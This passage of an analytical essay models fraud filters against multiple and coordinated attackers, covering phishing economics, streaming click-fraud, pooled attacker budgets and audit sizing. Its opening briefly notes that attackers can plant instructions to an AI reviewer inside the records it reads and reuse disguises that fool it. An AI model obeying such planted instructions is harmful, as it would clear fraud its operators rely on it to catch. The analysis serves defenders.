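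The survey concludes that the evidence doesn't yet support leaving critical security decisions entirely to AI. Only 9 of its 87 core studies used real alert data or a working operation, and few tested attackers who adapt. The survey's field studies of language models used GPT-4, which current models have far surpassed, so the survey is a better guide to what researchers have tested than to what AI reviewers can now do.

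The lack of tests against adaptive attackers matters more, because a model's mistakes, unlike missed reviews, are not random. A disguise that fools the model once will probably work again, and attackers can also hide instructions to the model in the records it reads. The shop's analysts could check a random sample of the payments the model clears. But if the model clears all 280 flagged payments on a day when ten attackers share a working disguise, the analysts can still check only 100, and the chance of review is back to 36%.

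## Attackers competing for the same money

Two thieves who have bought the same stolen card number are rivals. Whoever uses it first may reach the credit limit, so each attack leaves less for the other thief. This externality arises because the victim's money is limited, so it exists even when the filter doesn't react to attacks and there are enough analysts.

Competition changes the best threshold because the total damage is no longer the sum of what each attacker would take alone. Attacker A, with a cut-off of 2, would take 10 if it were alone, and the defender would block it at a loss of 2.28. Suppose attacker B, with a cut-off of 1, is after the same accounts and would empty them, for a total loss of 15 whether or not A also gets in. Blocking only A, with a threshold of 2, then saves nothing and raises the loss to 17.28, so the defender either blocks both attackers or does not filter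 at all. Blocking both with a threshold of 1 costs 15.87, while having no filter costs 15. B's arrival therefore makes it worthwhile to switch the filter off, which can't happen when the attackers' damages are additive.

This calculation takes the attackers' efforts as fixed, but rivals usually try harder to get in ahead of each other.

### Shares in proportion to effort

Economists describe such rivalry with a contest success function, which gives each side a chance of winning, or a share of the prize, that depends on everyone's effort. In the simplest version, shares are proportional to effort. If attacker $i$ makes effort $T_i$ at a cost of 1 per unit and the prize is $V$, its payoff is

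$$V\,\frac{T_i}{\sum_j T_j} - T_i .$$

Each attacker increases spending until one more unit brings in exactly one unit of money. With $n$ identical attackers competing for a prize $V$, each spends $V(n-1)/n^2$, for a total of $V(n-1)/n$. If the prize is 100, two attackers spend 50 between them and keep 25 each, while five spend 80 and keep 4 each. A cartel could have one member make a token effort and would keep almost all 100, but the victim loses 100 in every case.

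That changes once the defender's own effort enters the ratio. Hausken (2007), in *Protecting Complex Infrastructures Against Strategic Attackers*, gives the probability of a successful attack by several attackers on one target as

$$p = \frac{\sum_j T_j^m}{D^m + \sum_j T_j^m},$$

where $D$ is the defender's effort. The exponent $m$ measures how decisive a difference in effort is. At $m = 1$ effort counts proportionally, and a larger $m$ favours whichever side invests more. As $m$ grows without limit, the side with slightly more effort always wins, much as A always gets past a threshold slightly above its cut-off.

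When $m = 1$, the prize is 100 and the defence is fixed at 25, a cartel can no longer win with a token effort, because it has to compete with the defence. It spends 25 and takes half the prize on average. Two independent attackers spend 43 in total and take 63 on average, while five spend 61 and take 71. With a defence in place, rivalry among the attackers increases the victim's loss.

### Moving first and staying out

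In *Defending against multiple different attackers*, Hausken and Bier (2011) study one defender and several unequal attackers when everyone moves at once, when the defender moves first, and when the attackers move first. An invented example with identical attackers shows how much the order can matter. The prize is again 100, and each unit of effort costs an attacker 1 and the defender 0.6. The table gives the defender's total loss, which is the amount the attackers take plus the cost of the defence.

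| Independent attackers | All move at once | Defender moves first | Attackers move first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or one cartel | 60.9 | 58.3 | 51.0 |
| 2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 69.8 |
| 5 | 78.4 | 60.0 | 78.8 |

An attacker stays out if its first unit of effort would earn less than it costs, which happens here once everyone else's combined effort reaches 100. A defender who moves first can therefore buy 100 units of defence for 60 and face no attacks. This is the best choice against two or more attackers, but against one, the defender does slightly better by buying only 69 units and accepting some losses. If the attackers move first, they can count on a weaker defence, because a defender who sees few attacks has no reason to pay for 100 units.

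Hausken and Bier likewise find that a defender with an advantage may deter attacks by moving first, but is still attacked when it moves second. They conclude that proactive defence is important. The example supports this conclusion for independent attackers, but against a cartel the defender loses least by moving second, even though the attacks continue. The cartel holds back for the same reason as the coordinated group that faced a tightening filter.

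Hausken and Bier find that one particularly strong attacker may take so much that weaker ones withdraw, after which the defender concentrates on the strong one. Suppose a defender and two attackers all move at once, and each unit of effort costs the defender 1 and each attacker 1.5. Both attack, and the defender loses 50 and spends 25. If one attacker's cost then falls to 0.3, total effort rises from 50 to 77. At that level, another unit of effort would bring the weaker attacker at most 1.3, less than the 1.5 it costs, so it withdraws. The defender now faces only one attacker, but its combined losses and spending rise from 75 to 95. *Optimal defence-attack strategies between one defender and two attackers* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2020) reports the same kind of withdrawal in a model where the defender can also strike back.

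When only two sides compete under the ratio formula and choose their effort at the same time, neither withdraws. If one did, the other would cut its effort to almost nothing, and the first could then profit from even a small effort.

*A Study on a Sequential One-Defender-N-Attacker Game* (2019) warns that treating several attackers as one, a common shortcut, may lead to poor investment when their interests differ widely. Its numerical experiments compare this shortcut with modelling the attackers separately. The shortcut can also raise the defender's loss when the attackers are identical. In the example above, a defender who mistakes five independent attackers for one buys 69 units of defence, expects to lose 58.3 and loses 68.3. Full deterrence would have limited the loss to 60. The size of the error depends heavily on the cost of defence. At 1 per unit, the same mistake adds less than 1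 to the loss, and at 0.5 or below it adds nothing, because the defender would deter a single attacker too.

### Phishing as an overfished sea

In these contests, the prize stays the same however hard the attackers try. Herley and Florêncio (2008), in *A Profitless Endeavor*, argue that phishing, in which criminals trick people into revealing passwords, shrinks the prize. They compare it to fishing in open waters, because the pool of money that phishers can reach refills slowly, and each theft removes money from it and may make the victim more careful. More phishing increases the total taken until the pool is so depleted that further phishing reduces it.

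Independent phishers keep arriving as long as phishing pays better than their other options, so the average phisher ends up earning only what he could have earned elsewhere. A single owner of the pool would stop before earnings fell that far.

Suppose, as an invented example, that phishers work $E$ thousand hours a week and each hour brings in $40 - E$ dollars, while other work pays $10 an hour. A single organisation would work 15,000 hours and steal $375,000, while independent phishers would work 30,000 hours and steal $300,000. If a new tool or poorer job prospects halved the cost of an hour to $5, the independent phishers would work 35,000 hours and steal $175,000. The single organisation would steal more than before, about $394,000.

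Herley and Florêncio therefore read a growing volume of phishing as a sign of failure and suggest that total losses were probably falling. Their argument holds only if phishing costs little relative to what an untouched pool would yield. If an hour cost $30 in the example, the independent phishers would stop well before exhausting the pool. They would steal $300,000, compared with $175,000 for a single organisation, and cheaper tools would at first increase the total. Herley and Florêncio reply that phishing could not settle at such a low level unless something kept newcomers out or phishing was unprofitable at the peak. They cite a survey in which 66% of people had received phishing emails, but receiving an email is weak evidence that the pool is depleted.

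Herley and Florêncio's strongest evidence is against the large loss estimates of the time. One survey's national figure for phishing losses was based on about three victims. In another, on identity theft, including a single doubtful claim of $485,000 would have raised the national estimate from $15.6 billion to $27.9 billion. Two measurements of behaviour agreed more closely, finding that 0.4% and 0.34% of users a year entered passwords on phishing sites. They take 0.37% of 165 million American users, assume that half of them lose control of an account, and multiply by a median loss of $200. This gives $61 million a year, about a fiftieth of a well-known survey estimate. Divided among the 113,000 participants other researchers had counted in an underground market, it comes to about $540 each a year.

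This estimate of the total is probably too low because it uses the median loss. The total is the number of victims multiplied by the mean loss, which was $886 in the survey that supplied the median. Using the mean would give about $270 million. Herley and Florêncio distrust the mean because a few exaggerated claims can inflate it, but a few real, large losses would also raise it. They acknowledge that their figure could easily be off by a factor of two or more.

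The average also doesn't show how the money is divided, and a few operations can be very profitable even when average earnings are low. One of the studies they use attributes about half of all phishing to a single group, the rockphish gang. A gang of that size would bear much of the loss from depleting the pool, so it would have more reason to hold back than thousands of separate phishers. If it also took half of the $61 million, it would have earned about $30 million. In a more recent case, one man, Michael Smith, took more than $8 million from music streaming platforms with AI-generated songs and bots, according to VICE's *How Deezer Is Fighting Fraudulent Streams As AI Music Uploads Reach Millions*.

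Herley and Florêncio also explain why people keep phishing if most earn so little. Stories of easy money attract newcomers, and experienced phishers may do better by selling them tools than by phishing.

### Fake streams and a shared pot

Many music platforms pool their subscription income and pay artists in proportion to their streams, which is called the pro-rata rule. An artist who buys fake streams therefore takes money from all the others, including those who also cheat. *On click-fraud under pro-rata revenue sharing rule* (Yu, 2026) models this as a contest between artists who start with unequal audiences.

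A fake subscriber costs the artist $\delta$, which includes a subscription price of 1, and the platform passes a fraction $\beta$ of each subscription on to artists. Each fake subscriber streams the artist's music $\lambda_0$ times, the most that the platform fails to detect, while a genuine subscriber streams $\bar\lambda$ times on average. Let $d_i$ be artist $i$'s share of genuine streams and $t_i$ its fake streams as a fraction of all genuine streams. Apart from a constant and a change of units, the artist's net gain is

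$$\frac{d_i + t_i}{1 + \sum_j t_j}\,V - t_i, \qquad V = \frac{\lambda_0 - \bar\lambda}{\bar\lambda}\cdot\frac{\beta}{\delta - \beta}.$$

$V$ is large when fake subscribers can stream much more than genuine ones without detection and cost little.

If nobody else cheats, an artist's first small amount of fraud earns $V(1 - d_i)$ per unit and costs 1. The $d_i$ is subtracted because fake streams lower the value of every stream, including the artist's own genuine ones. Artists with tiny audiences lose almost nothing this way, so they are the first to cheat. Yu proves that if $V(1 - d_i)$ is at most 1 even for the smallest artist, every artist does best by being honest, whatever the others do. If it exceeds 1 for that artist, there is exactly one equilibrium, and it involves fraud. The cheaters all end up with the same total of genuine and fake streams, and artists who already have at least that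 many genuine streams stay honest.

In an invented example, three artists have 75%, 20% and 5% of genuine streams. Genuine subscribers average 600 streams a month, and fake ones can reach 2,400. With $\beta = 0.7$ and $\delta = 1.4$, $V$ is 3. The two smaller artists cheat, and there are 5% more fake streams than genuine ones. After paying for the fraud, the smallest artist earns twice as much as if everyone were honest. The middle artist earns 12% less than if everyone were honest, because it loses more to the smallest artist's fraud than it gains from its own. The largest artist, who stays honest, earns 38% less.

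If the two cheaters planned their fraud together, they would buy only enough fake streams to equal 50% of the genuine ones. Their joint income would be higher than when they cheat separately, and the honest artist would lose 25% instead of 38%.

The detection limit $\lambda_0$ acts as a threshold in this model. To make honesty best for all three artists, the platform would have to catch every fake subscriber with more than about 1,230 streams a month, roughly twice the genuine average. Many real enthusiasts presumably listen that much, but Yu does not include the resulting false alarms. Yu also proves that total streams can never exceed $V$ times genuine streams, and argues that pro-rata is therefore more robust than its critics suggest. The strength of this bound depends on detection. With $V = 3$ there are at most two fake streams for each genuine one, but if fake subscribers could reach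 6,000 streams a month undetected, the maximum would be eight.

The platform could instead change how it divides the money. Under a user-centric rule, each subscriber's payment goes only to the artists that subscriber plays, so a fake subscriber costs 1.4 and returns 0.7, and fraud never pays. Combining this rule with the pro-rata rule also works if the pro-rata part is small enough, at most 35% in the example. A minimum number of streams for payment, such as the 1,000 a year that Spotify announced in late 2023, is less promising. Yu finds that a low minimum doesn't affect cheaters who already exceed it, while a slightly higher one can lead them to buy more fake streams to qualify, which leaves every artist worse off.

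Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, reports that the French streaming platform Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, but up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. Across the whole catalogue, 8% of streams were fraudulent, according to CelebrityAccess' *Deezer Makes Its AI Detection Tech Available To The Music Industry* (2026). AI-generated tracks therefore accounted for at most about a third of the fraud that Deezer detected.

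These figures can't test Yu's model, because Deezer pays nothing for the fake streams it detects and the model is about the ones it misses. But they fit the prediction that cheaters have few genuine listeners. At the highest estimate, only 15% of the streams of AI-generated tracks were genuine.

### How the kind of damage affects the threshold

When attackers deplete a shared pool, a moderately strict filter can increase the total theft. Suppose a filter in the phishing example stops half of all phishing emails, so that each hour's worth of delivered email now costs $20. Fewer phishing emails compete for victims, the pool recovers, and the independent phishers steal $400,000 a week instead of $300,000. The filter has to stop more than two-thirds of the emails before theft falls below its original level, and at three-quarters phishing stops paying. Against a single phishing organisation, a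 filter that stops half the emails reduces weekly theft from $375,000 to $300,000.

The filter can still be useful against independent phishers, because stolen money is only part of the damage. Herley and Florêncio consider the loss of trust in email and online commerce more serious, and they reject encouraging more phishing to drive down its profits. Lost trust presumably depends on how much phishing reaches people, which the filter reduces from 30,000 to 20,000 hours' worth a week. Ignoring false alarms, the filter is worthwhile if each hour's worth of phishing that reaches people does more than $10 of harm beyond the theft.

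In other cases, damage rises with the attackers' total effort from the start. *Commitment Against Front Running Attacks* (2023) studies attackers who exploit pending transactions on a blockchain by getting their own processed first. The attacker who spends the most wins the right to attack. When two attackers are similarly strong, both overspend and the weaker one expects to earn nothing. The paper proposes a procedure that can reduce this competition, benefiting both the attackers and the honest user.

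Sometimes only one attacker needs to break in for the attack to succeed. If each of 100 independent attackers has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%. To bring that down to 1%, the defender has to reduce each attacker's chance to about 0.01%. *Defense in Depth* (2019) finds that the defences needed grow only slowly with the number of attackers, and more slowly still when the attackers tend to succeed or fail together. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) applies similar reasoning to AI. Copies of today's computer worms usually all succeed or all fail against a given target, but AI agents could each try something different. Lohn finds that small improvements in the number or quality of defences can offset very large increases in the scale of attack.

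Lowering a single threshold flags many more honest items than adding checks does for the same protection. Suppose attack scores follow a bell curve centered on 4 and honest scores follow one centered on 0, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.67 lets 1% of attacks through and flags 5% of honest items. Letting only 0.01% of attacks through requires a threshold of 0.28, which flags 39% of honest items. Keeping the threshold at 1.67 and adding two checks, each of which stops 90% of the remaining attacks and flags 5% of the remaining honest items, would achieve the same reduction while flagging 14% of honest items in total. The checks have to rely on different evidence, because a disguise that fools all of them at once would cancel the benefit.

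## What changes when attackers coordinate

Coordinated attackers choose their actions jointly and may pool budgets, information or timing. Coordination sometimes helps the defender, as when a group sends fewer attacks so that a reactive filter stays lenient, and sometimes hurts it. In one published game, it makes no difference. Starting from that game and dropping its assumptions one at a time shows the effect of each form of coordination separately.

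### Scanning a network

Akrida, Deligkas and colleagues (2019), in *Connected Subgraph Defense Games*, study a computer network in which each of $k$ attackers chooses one machine to infect. The defender can scan only $\lambda$ machines at a time, which must form a connected part of the network. An attacker's payoff is its probability of escaping the scan, and the defender wants to catch as many attackers as possible on average. Both sides may choose at random.

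Let $p_i$ be the probability that the scan covers machine $i$, and let $p^*$ be the highest coverage that the defender can guarantee for every machine at once. Akrida and colleagues prove that the players are in a Nash equilibrium exactly when three conditions hold:

1. The defender scans in a way that gives even the least covered machine a coverage of $p^*$.
2. The attackers choose only machines with a coverage of exactly $p^*$.
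3. Every set of machines that the defender sometimes scans contains, on average, at least as many attackers as any other set it could scan.

Suppose there are three machines in a row and a defender who can scan two neighbours at a time. Every scan includes the middle machine, so the defender does best to scan the left and right pairs half the time each. Each end machine then has a coverage of one half, and the attackers use only the ends. With four attackers, the defender catches two on average. Both ends must have the same average number of attackers, since otherwise the defender would always scan the fuller end.

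Suppose a coordinator directs all four attackers and wants as many as possible to escape. The expected number of escapes is the sum of the four escape probabilities, each of which depends only on where that attacker goes and on the defender's coverage. The coordinator can therefore maximise each probability separately by sending every attacker to one of the least covered machines, where each would have gone anyway. The defender's condition involves only average numbers of attackers, so it does not change either. The equilibria are thus the same whether the attackers are independent or coordinated, and in both cases the defender catches $k\,p^*$ attackers on average.

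Coordination can still change how much the result varies from day to day. If two attackers go to each end, the defender always catches two. If the coordinator tosses a coin and sends all four to the same end, the defender catches either all of them or none. A defender who could cope with two infections but not four would prefer the first case, though the model uses only averages.

The result holds because each attacker's payoff depends only on its own choice and the defender's coverage, so attackers neither compete with nor protect each other. They also have nothing to pool, since none can help another escape the scan and all know the defender's strategy. Attackers A and B satisfy the same conditions when they face a fixed threshold. If they agree to act together but each still disguises its own item with its own budget, the best threshold remains 1 and the defender's loss remains 15.87.

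### Pooled budgets

Suppose that A and B can also transfer their budgets of 2 and 3, for a joint budget of 5. Both items start at a score of 4. Getting both below a threshold $t$ takes a total reduction of slightly more than $2(4-t)$, so the pair can do this whenever $t$ is above 1.5. If they use the whole budget on one item, it can pass any threshold above $-1$. When only one item can pass, they choose B's, which is worth 15 rather than 10.

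| Threshold | Cost of false alarms | Total loss, separate budgets | Total loss, pooled budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 84.13 | 84.13 | 84.13 |
| 1 | 15.87 | 15.87 | 30.87 |
| 1.5 | 6.68 | 21.68 | 21.68 |
| 2 | 2.28 | 17.28 | 27.28 |
| No filter | 0 | 25 | 25 |

The best threshold rises from 1 to 1.5, so the defender uses a looser filter even though the attackers have become more capable. The defender's loss rises from 15.87 to 21.68. A threshold of 1 used to stop both attackers, but now B can borrow from A and get through. Stopping everything would require a threshold of $-1$ and would flag 84% of honest customers, so the defender accepts the loss to B and sets the threshold just low enough to keep the second item out.

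In general, a group with a joint budget $K$ and several items that start at a score $s$ can get $j$ of them through whenever

$$t > s - \frac{K}{j}.$$

For two items, this gives the average attacker's cut-off, 1.5, which was never the right threshold for separate budgets but is right for a pooled one, because the pair can divide it evenly. A defender who modelled the pair as one average attacker would still expect to lose only 6.68, because that model leaves out the option of spending the entire budget on one item. Treating the pair as one attacker with a single item, a budget of 5 and damage of 25 would be the opposite mistake, as the defender would switch the filter off and lose 25.

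Pooling the attackers' budgets can loosen or tighten the filter. If B's damage is 10 instead of 15, pooling lowers the best threshold from 2 to 1.5 and raises the loss from 12.28 to 16.68.

If a defender isn't sure whether A and B pool their budgets, the best threshold depends on how likely pooling is. It is 1 if the probability is below about 28%, 2 if it is between 28% and 44%, and 1.5 if it is higher. In the middle range, pooling is likely enough to make a threshold of 1 risky but not likely enough to justify the extra false alarms at 1.5.

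Whether attackers can pool a budget depends on what it consists of. If A owns a stock of old customer accounts that make payments look trustworthy, it can give some to B, but then has fewer for itself. But A can copy B's technique without B losing anything, and both would then have a budget of 3 and a cut-off of 1. The best threshold would stay at 1 and the loss at 15.87, because the defender already blocks everything the technique can achieve. If B's damage were 10, though, copying would lower the best threshold from 2 to 1.

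Some attacks need several ingredients that no attacker has alone. Guo, An and colleagues (2016), in *Coalitional Security Games*, model this for terrorist groups. Each group has certain skills, which it can use in a limited number of attacks, and each type of target requires a particular set of skills. The value $v(C)$ of a coalition $C$ is the total value of the best set of attacks that its members can carry out together. Two coalitions $C$ and $D$ with no members in common can always merge and carry on with their separate plans, so

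$$v(C \cup D) \ge v(C) + v(D).$$

Attackers can gain a lot by merging. If one criminal has ten stolen cards and another has six safe delivery addresses, neither can steal anything alone, but together they can make six purchases.

The defender in this model pays to cut links between attackers rather than to guard the targets. For example, it might close the front companies through which attackers send money. Any attackers who remain connected form one coalition. Likewise, preventing A and B from trading accounts would be worth up to about 5.8 to the defender, the increase in its loss from pooling. Choosing which links to cut is much harder in a large network. Guo and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can come arbitrarily close to the best choice in every case.

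### Knowledge, restraint and timing

Attackers who already know the threshold gain nothing by telling each other about it. In practice, they may have to find it by sending test items. Finding a whole-number threshold on a scale from 0 to 99 takes about seven tests, so ten attackers working separately would need about 70 in total, while a group that shares its results would need seven. Sharing matters most when each attacker can send few tests. With only one test, an attacker learns which half of the scale contains the threshold, but seven such attackers can find it exactly if they take turns and share their results. The defender could change the threshold often to make old results useless, but a group can also find the new threshold sooner than an attacker working alone.

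Knowing the threshold helps an attacker only if disguising an attack has a downside. A can lower its score by 2 without losing anything, so it would lower it by the full 2 even if it had no idea where the threshold was. By contrast, a thief who has to steal less per payment to look ordinary benefits from knowing exactly how much is safe to steal.

A group can also agree to hold back or to attack at the same time. The four attackers facing a reactive filter held back when they cut their joint volume from 0.64 to 0.40. Attacking at the same time is especially useful when review capacity is limited. Suppose each of the ten attackers who face the shop's 100 daily reviews can attack on only one day out of ten. If each takes a different day, the filter flags 100 payments a day, the analysts review all of them and no fraud gets through. If all ten choose the same day, 129 of their 200 payments get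 through. Independent attackers might also pick the same day by chance or because of a holiday sale, but each would risk attacking alone and having every payment caught.

### When a group is equivalent to one attacker

La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Reflections and Fragments* that a defender can treat a coordinated group as a single attacker if the members share an objective, see the same history of play and all observe a random signal, such as a coin toss, that the defender does not see. Each action of the single attacker combines one action from each member, so two attackers with three actions each become one attacker with nine.

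The proof shows that a coordinated group and a single attacker can each reproduce the other's behaviour. Any joint plan assigns a probability to each combination of actions, and a single attacker can choose combinations with the same probabilities. The group can imitate any single attacker by drawing a combination at random and having each member carry out its own part. The defender sees the same behaviour in both cases, so any given filter produces the same results against the group as against the single attacker.

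The published formula for the first direction wrongly weights the possible signals by their original probabilities in every round. If the attackers rely on one coin toss for several rounds, their early actions reveal how it landed, so the weights should be the signals' probabilities given the history so far. With this correction, the result holds.

Without a common signal, the members can only randomise separately, so the group is no longer equivalent to a single attacker. Two attackers who each toss their own coin to choose between Monday and Tuesday will pick the same day only half the time. A single attacker, or a pair who share one coin toss, can attack twice on the same day every week without the defender being able to predict which day.

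Pooling enlarges the set of actions further. With separate budgets, A can lower its item's score by up to 2 and B can lower its own by up to 3. With a pooled budget, they can choose any two reductions that add up to no more than 5, including 0 for A's item and 5 for B's. A defender can still model the pair as one attacker, but that attacker must have two items and a shared budget. Combining only the actions A and B had before would leave out the ones that let B pass a threshold of 1.

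La Malfa and colleagues add that a defender who is safe against a fully coordinated group is also safe against the same attackers acting independently or with partial coordination, because the group could do anything those attackers could. This reasoning requires a guarantee against everything the group is able to do, so it doesn't apply to a defender who only predicts what the group will find most profitable. For example, the coordinated group facing a reactive filter harmed the defender less than the same four attackers did acting independently, because the group chose to hold back.

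The guarantee can also increase the defender's loss. A threshold of 1.5 limits the loss to 21.68 whether or not A and B pool their budgets, but if they don't, a threshold of 1 would reduce it to 15.87.

### Partners with different interests

Most criminals who work together still care more about their own share than about the group's total. Suppose B, like A, gains whatever the defender loses, and the defender has moved its threshold to 1.5 because of the pooled budget. B can reach a score of 1 alone, so it no longer needs help to get through. A's budget matters only as a threat, because without it the defender would return to a threshold of 1 and B would earn nothing. If the defender is slow to change the threshold, B can drop A and keep the entire 15 in the meantime. If A expects this, it may refuse to join unless B pays in advance.

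*Co-opetition Equilibrium in Adversarial Team Games with Heterogeneous Utilities* (Zhang, 2026) shows how badly a plan can fail if it ignores such conflicts. Its example is the game of chicken, which could describe two fraudsters exploiting the same gap in a filter. Each can use the gap cautiously or greedily, and if both are greedy, the defender closes it. The payoffs are as follows, with the first fraudster's listed first.

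| | Second is cautious | Second is greedy |
|---|---|---|
| First is cautious | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First is greedy | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the two fraudsters acted as one attacker, they would always be cautious and earn 12 in total. But each would rather be greedy while the other is cautious, because the greedy one then earns 7 instead of 6. If one is greedy, the total falls to 9, and if both are, they earn nothing.

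The two fraudsters can do better by following a mediator who chooses at random and privately tells each one how to act. Half the time the mediator tells both to be cautious, a quarter of the time it tells only the first to be greedy, and a quarter of the time it tells only the second to be greedy. A fraudster told to be greedy knows that the other will be cautious, so it prefers to comply. One told to be cautious knows that the other will be cautious with probability two-thirds. Caution then earns $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 6 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 2 = 4.67$ on average and greed earns $\tfrac{2}{3}\times 7 = 4.67$, so disobeying brings no gain. Together the pair earns 10.5 on average, more than the 9.33 of the best equilibrium without a mediator.

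Zhang calls this arrangement a co-opetition equilibrium. Team members coordinate their actions against an opponent, no member can gain by ignoring its instructions, and the opponent's strategy is a best response to the team's. Such an equilibrium always exists, because every Nash equilibrium is one, but finding the best one for the team is NP-hard.

A team whose members have different interests can still act as a single player if it meets Zhang's condition that whatever a member gains or loses by departing from the plan is proportional to what the whole team gains or loses. If the opponent also loses exactly what the team gains, a linear program can find the solution. Paying each member a fixed share of the total takings meets Zhang's condition. If the two fraudsters split everything equally, one who turned greedy would reduce its own income from 6 to 4.5. Side payments can therefore make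 partners with conflicting goals act almost as one attacker, but each partner has to be able to check what the other has stolen.

Partners who can't check or enforce payments may still cooperate if they expect to keep working together. In the volume example, an attacker that breaks the agreement earns 0.0625 instead of 0.04 in that round, but only about 0.0256 in every later round if the others then abandon it. Keeping the agreement therefore earns more overall if the chance of another round is always at least 61%. *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) extends this analysis to attackers with different success rates and costs, and looks for the member whose situation puts the agreement most at risk. The defender could concentrate on that member, for example by making its accounts less likely to survive until the next round.

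### Breaking up a partnership

*A Game Theoretic Approach on Addressing Collusion among Human Adversaries* (Gholami, Wilder and colleagues, 2016) studies how a defender can break up a partnership between two poachers who hunt in separate halves of a park. The poachers can work alone or collude. If they collude, each successful attack brings a bonus $\epsilon$ and they split all their gains equally. The defender guards the two halves unequally so that one poacher does better alone.

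Gholami and colleagues prove that, to discourage collusion, the defender never has to make the two poachers' expected earnings alone differ by more than $2\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the bonus each gets for colluding. For example, if the bonus is 1 and each poacher would earn 4 alone, each could earn up to 5 by colluding. If the defender moves some guards so that one poacher would earn 5 alone and the other 3, they can earn at most $5 + 3 + 2 = 10$ by colluding, or 5 each, so the first poacher has no reason to share.

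The defender's method depends on the equal split. If the poachers agreed that the first would take 6 and the second 4, both would do better than they would alone, and they would keep working together. The method therefore works best against partners who have a fixed rule for sharing or don't trust each other enough to negotiate a different one.

To see how people behave in this situation, Gholami and colleagues recruited players online to act as poachers. Each player saw the likely catch and the risk at every site, chose one of nine sites for a snare, and decided whether to collude with the player on the other side. Partnerships were harder to break when rewards varied more between sites.

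A single threshold can also affect partners unequally. At 1.5, B can pass alone but A can't, so B has no immediate reason to share. The defender loses 21.68 at that threshold whether or not A and B work together. Separating them would help the defender only if they stayed apart after it lowered the threshold to 1, where B would again need A's help.

### Coalitions and the audit budget

In a Nash equilibrium, two players may still be able to gain by changing their actions together. *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity* (2024), a review, notes that this weakness has attracted little attention because most studies have only two players. One remedy is a $k$-resilient equilibrium, in which no group of up to $k$ players can gain by a joint change. The review objects that this definition allows any subset of players to collude, although real attackers may have only certain partners.

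*Combatting Misreporting Fraud in Government Benefits Programs* (Jalota, Tsao and Pavone, 2026) uses a similar idea to calculate how much an administrator needs to spend on audits. In the simplest version of the model, some people are entitled to a low benefit and others to one that is $\Delta$ higher. An audit costs $c$. A person caught claiming too much receives only the correct benefit and pays a fine $f$. Auditing a false claim therefore brings the administrator $\Delta + f$, so audits are worthwhile only if the share of high claims that are false exceeds $c/(\Delta + f)$.

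Their case study concerns a programme that pays the commuting costs of federal employees in Washington, D.C. They set the two benefits at \$50 and \$105 a month and the fine at \$300, and one of the audit costs they try is \$75. At that cost, audits are worthwhile only if more than 21% of high claims are false. If half the employees are entitled to each benefit, those entitled to the low one can falsely claim the high one about 27% of the time before audits become worthwhile. In equilibrium they lie at that rate, and the administrator audits nobody.

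The administrator still needs a budget, because the threat of audits is what keeps people from lying more. Someone who lied every month instead of 27% of the time would gain about \$40 a month on average. An 11% chance of an audit would cancel this gain, at an average cost of \$8.51. If a coalition of $l$ people started lying every month together, the administrator would have to threaten all of them at once. Jalota and colleagues prove that an equilibrium in which no coalition of up to $l$ people can gain exists if the budget is at least

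$$l\,c\,\frac{\Delta\,(1-\pi)}{\Delta + f},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of lying in equilibrium, here 27%. The budget grows in proportion to the largest coalition, but doesn't depend on the total number of claimants. The shop with limited reviews, by contrast, needed another 10 reviews a day for every potential attacker, because it had to make fraud unprofitable even if everybody attempted it. Jalota and colleagues show that their equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one.

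The budget in this example comes to about \$1,280 a month with coalitions of up to 150 people. Excess payments for 4,000 employees are about \$29,500 a month, so guarding against such coalitions adds only about 4% to the total cost. Jalota and colleagues also find a small difference between coalitions of 150 and no coalitions in their simulations. Excess payments would be \$110,000 if there were no audits and everyone with the low entitlement lied. A budget large enough for a coalition of all 4,000 employees would still bring the total to only about \$63,500.

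These figures are probably too favourable. The administrator in the model knows how often each person lies, whereas a real one sees only the claims and can't tell when somebody starts lying more. The coalition result covers only two benefit levels and requires members to randomise separately, so it excludes groups that coordinate through a common signal. The limit of 150 comes from a popular estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain. It may suit colleagues who exchange tips, but a criminal with 300 stolen identities doesn't need to maintain any relationships.

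If the administrator budgeted for 150 people and spread its audits evenly over such a ring, each identity would face an audit chance of less than 6%. Lying every month would then bring in an average of about \$35 a month per identity after allowing for audits, compared with about \$15 for lying 27% of the time. To set the right budget, the administrator has to estimate the size of the largest ring, and the best evidence may be the traces its members leave in common.

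## Detecting groups of coordinated attackers

A criminal with 300 stolen identities would use up much of the profit by giving each one its own phone, bank card and delivery address, so some of the identities share these. The identities may also act at the same time or go after the same target, as when hundreds of fake subscribers stream the same little-known artist. The defender can use these links as evidence against items that look harmless individually.

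### Adding up weak evidence

Blocking attacker B, whose cut-off is 1, also blocks the 15.87% of honest items that score 1 or more. Suppose B sends items from ten accounts on the same device, each with a score of 1. The defender can average the scores of all the accounts on a device. If honest scores are independent, the average over $n$ honest accounts has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 0.32 for ten accounts. Only 0.08% of honest groups of ten would then average 1 or more, so the defender could block all ten of B's items with very few false alarms.

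But people who share a device tend to resemble each other. A family on holiday shops from the same foreign hotel, and colleagues in an office order the same unusual equipment. If any two members' scores have a correlation of $r$, the variance of the group's average is

$$\frac{1 + (n-1)\,r}{n}$$

instead of $1/n$. The table shows how many honest groups average 1 or more.

| Accounts in the group | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.3 |
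|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2 | 7.9% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 1.3% | 6.6% |
| 10 | 0.08% | 5.0% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 3.6% |

In groups of ten accounts, a defender who wrongly assumes the accounts are independent flags about 64 times as many honest groups as expected. Larger groups hardly help, because the variance never falls below $r$, so the chance of a false alarm for an office stays above 3% however many people work there.

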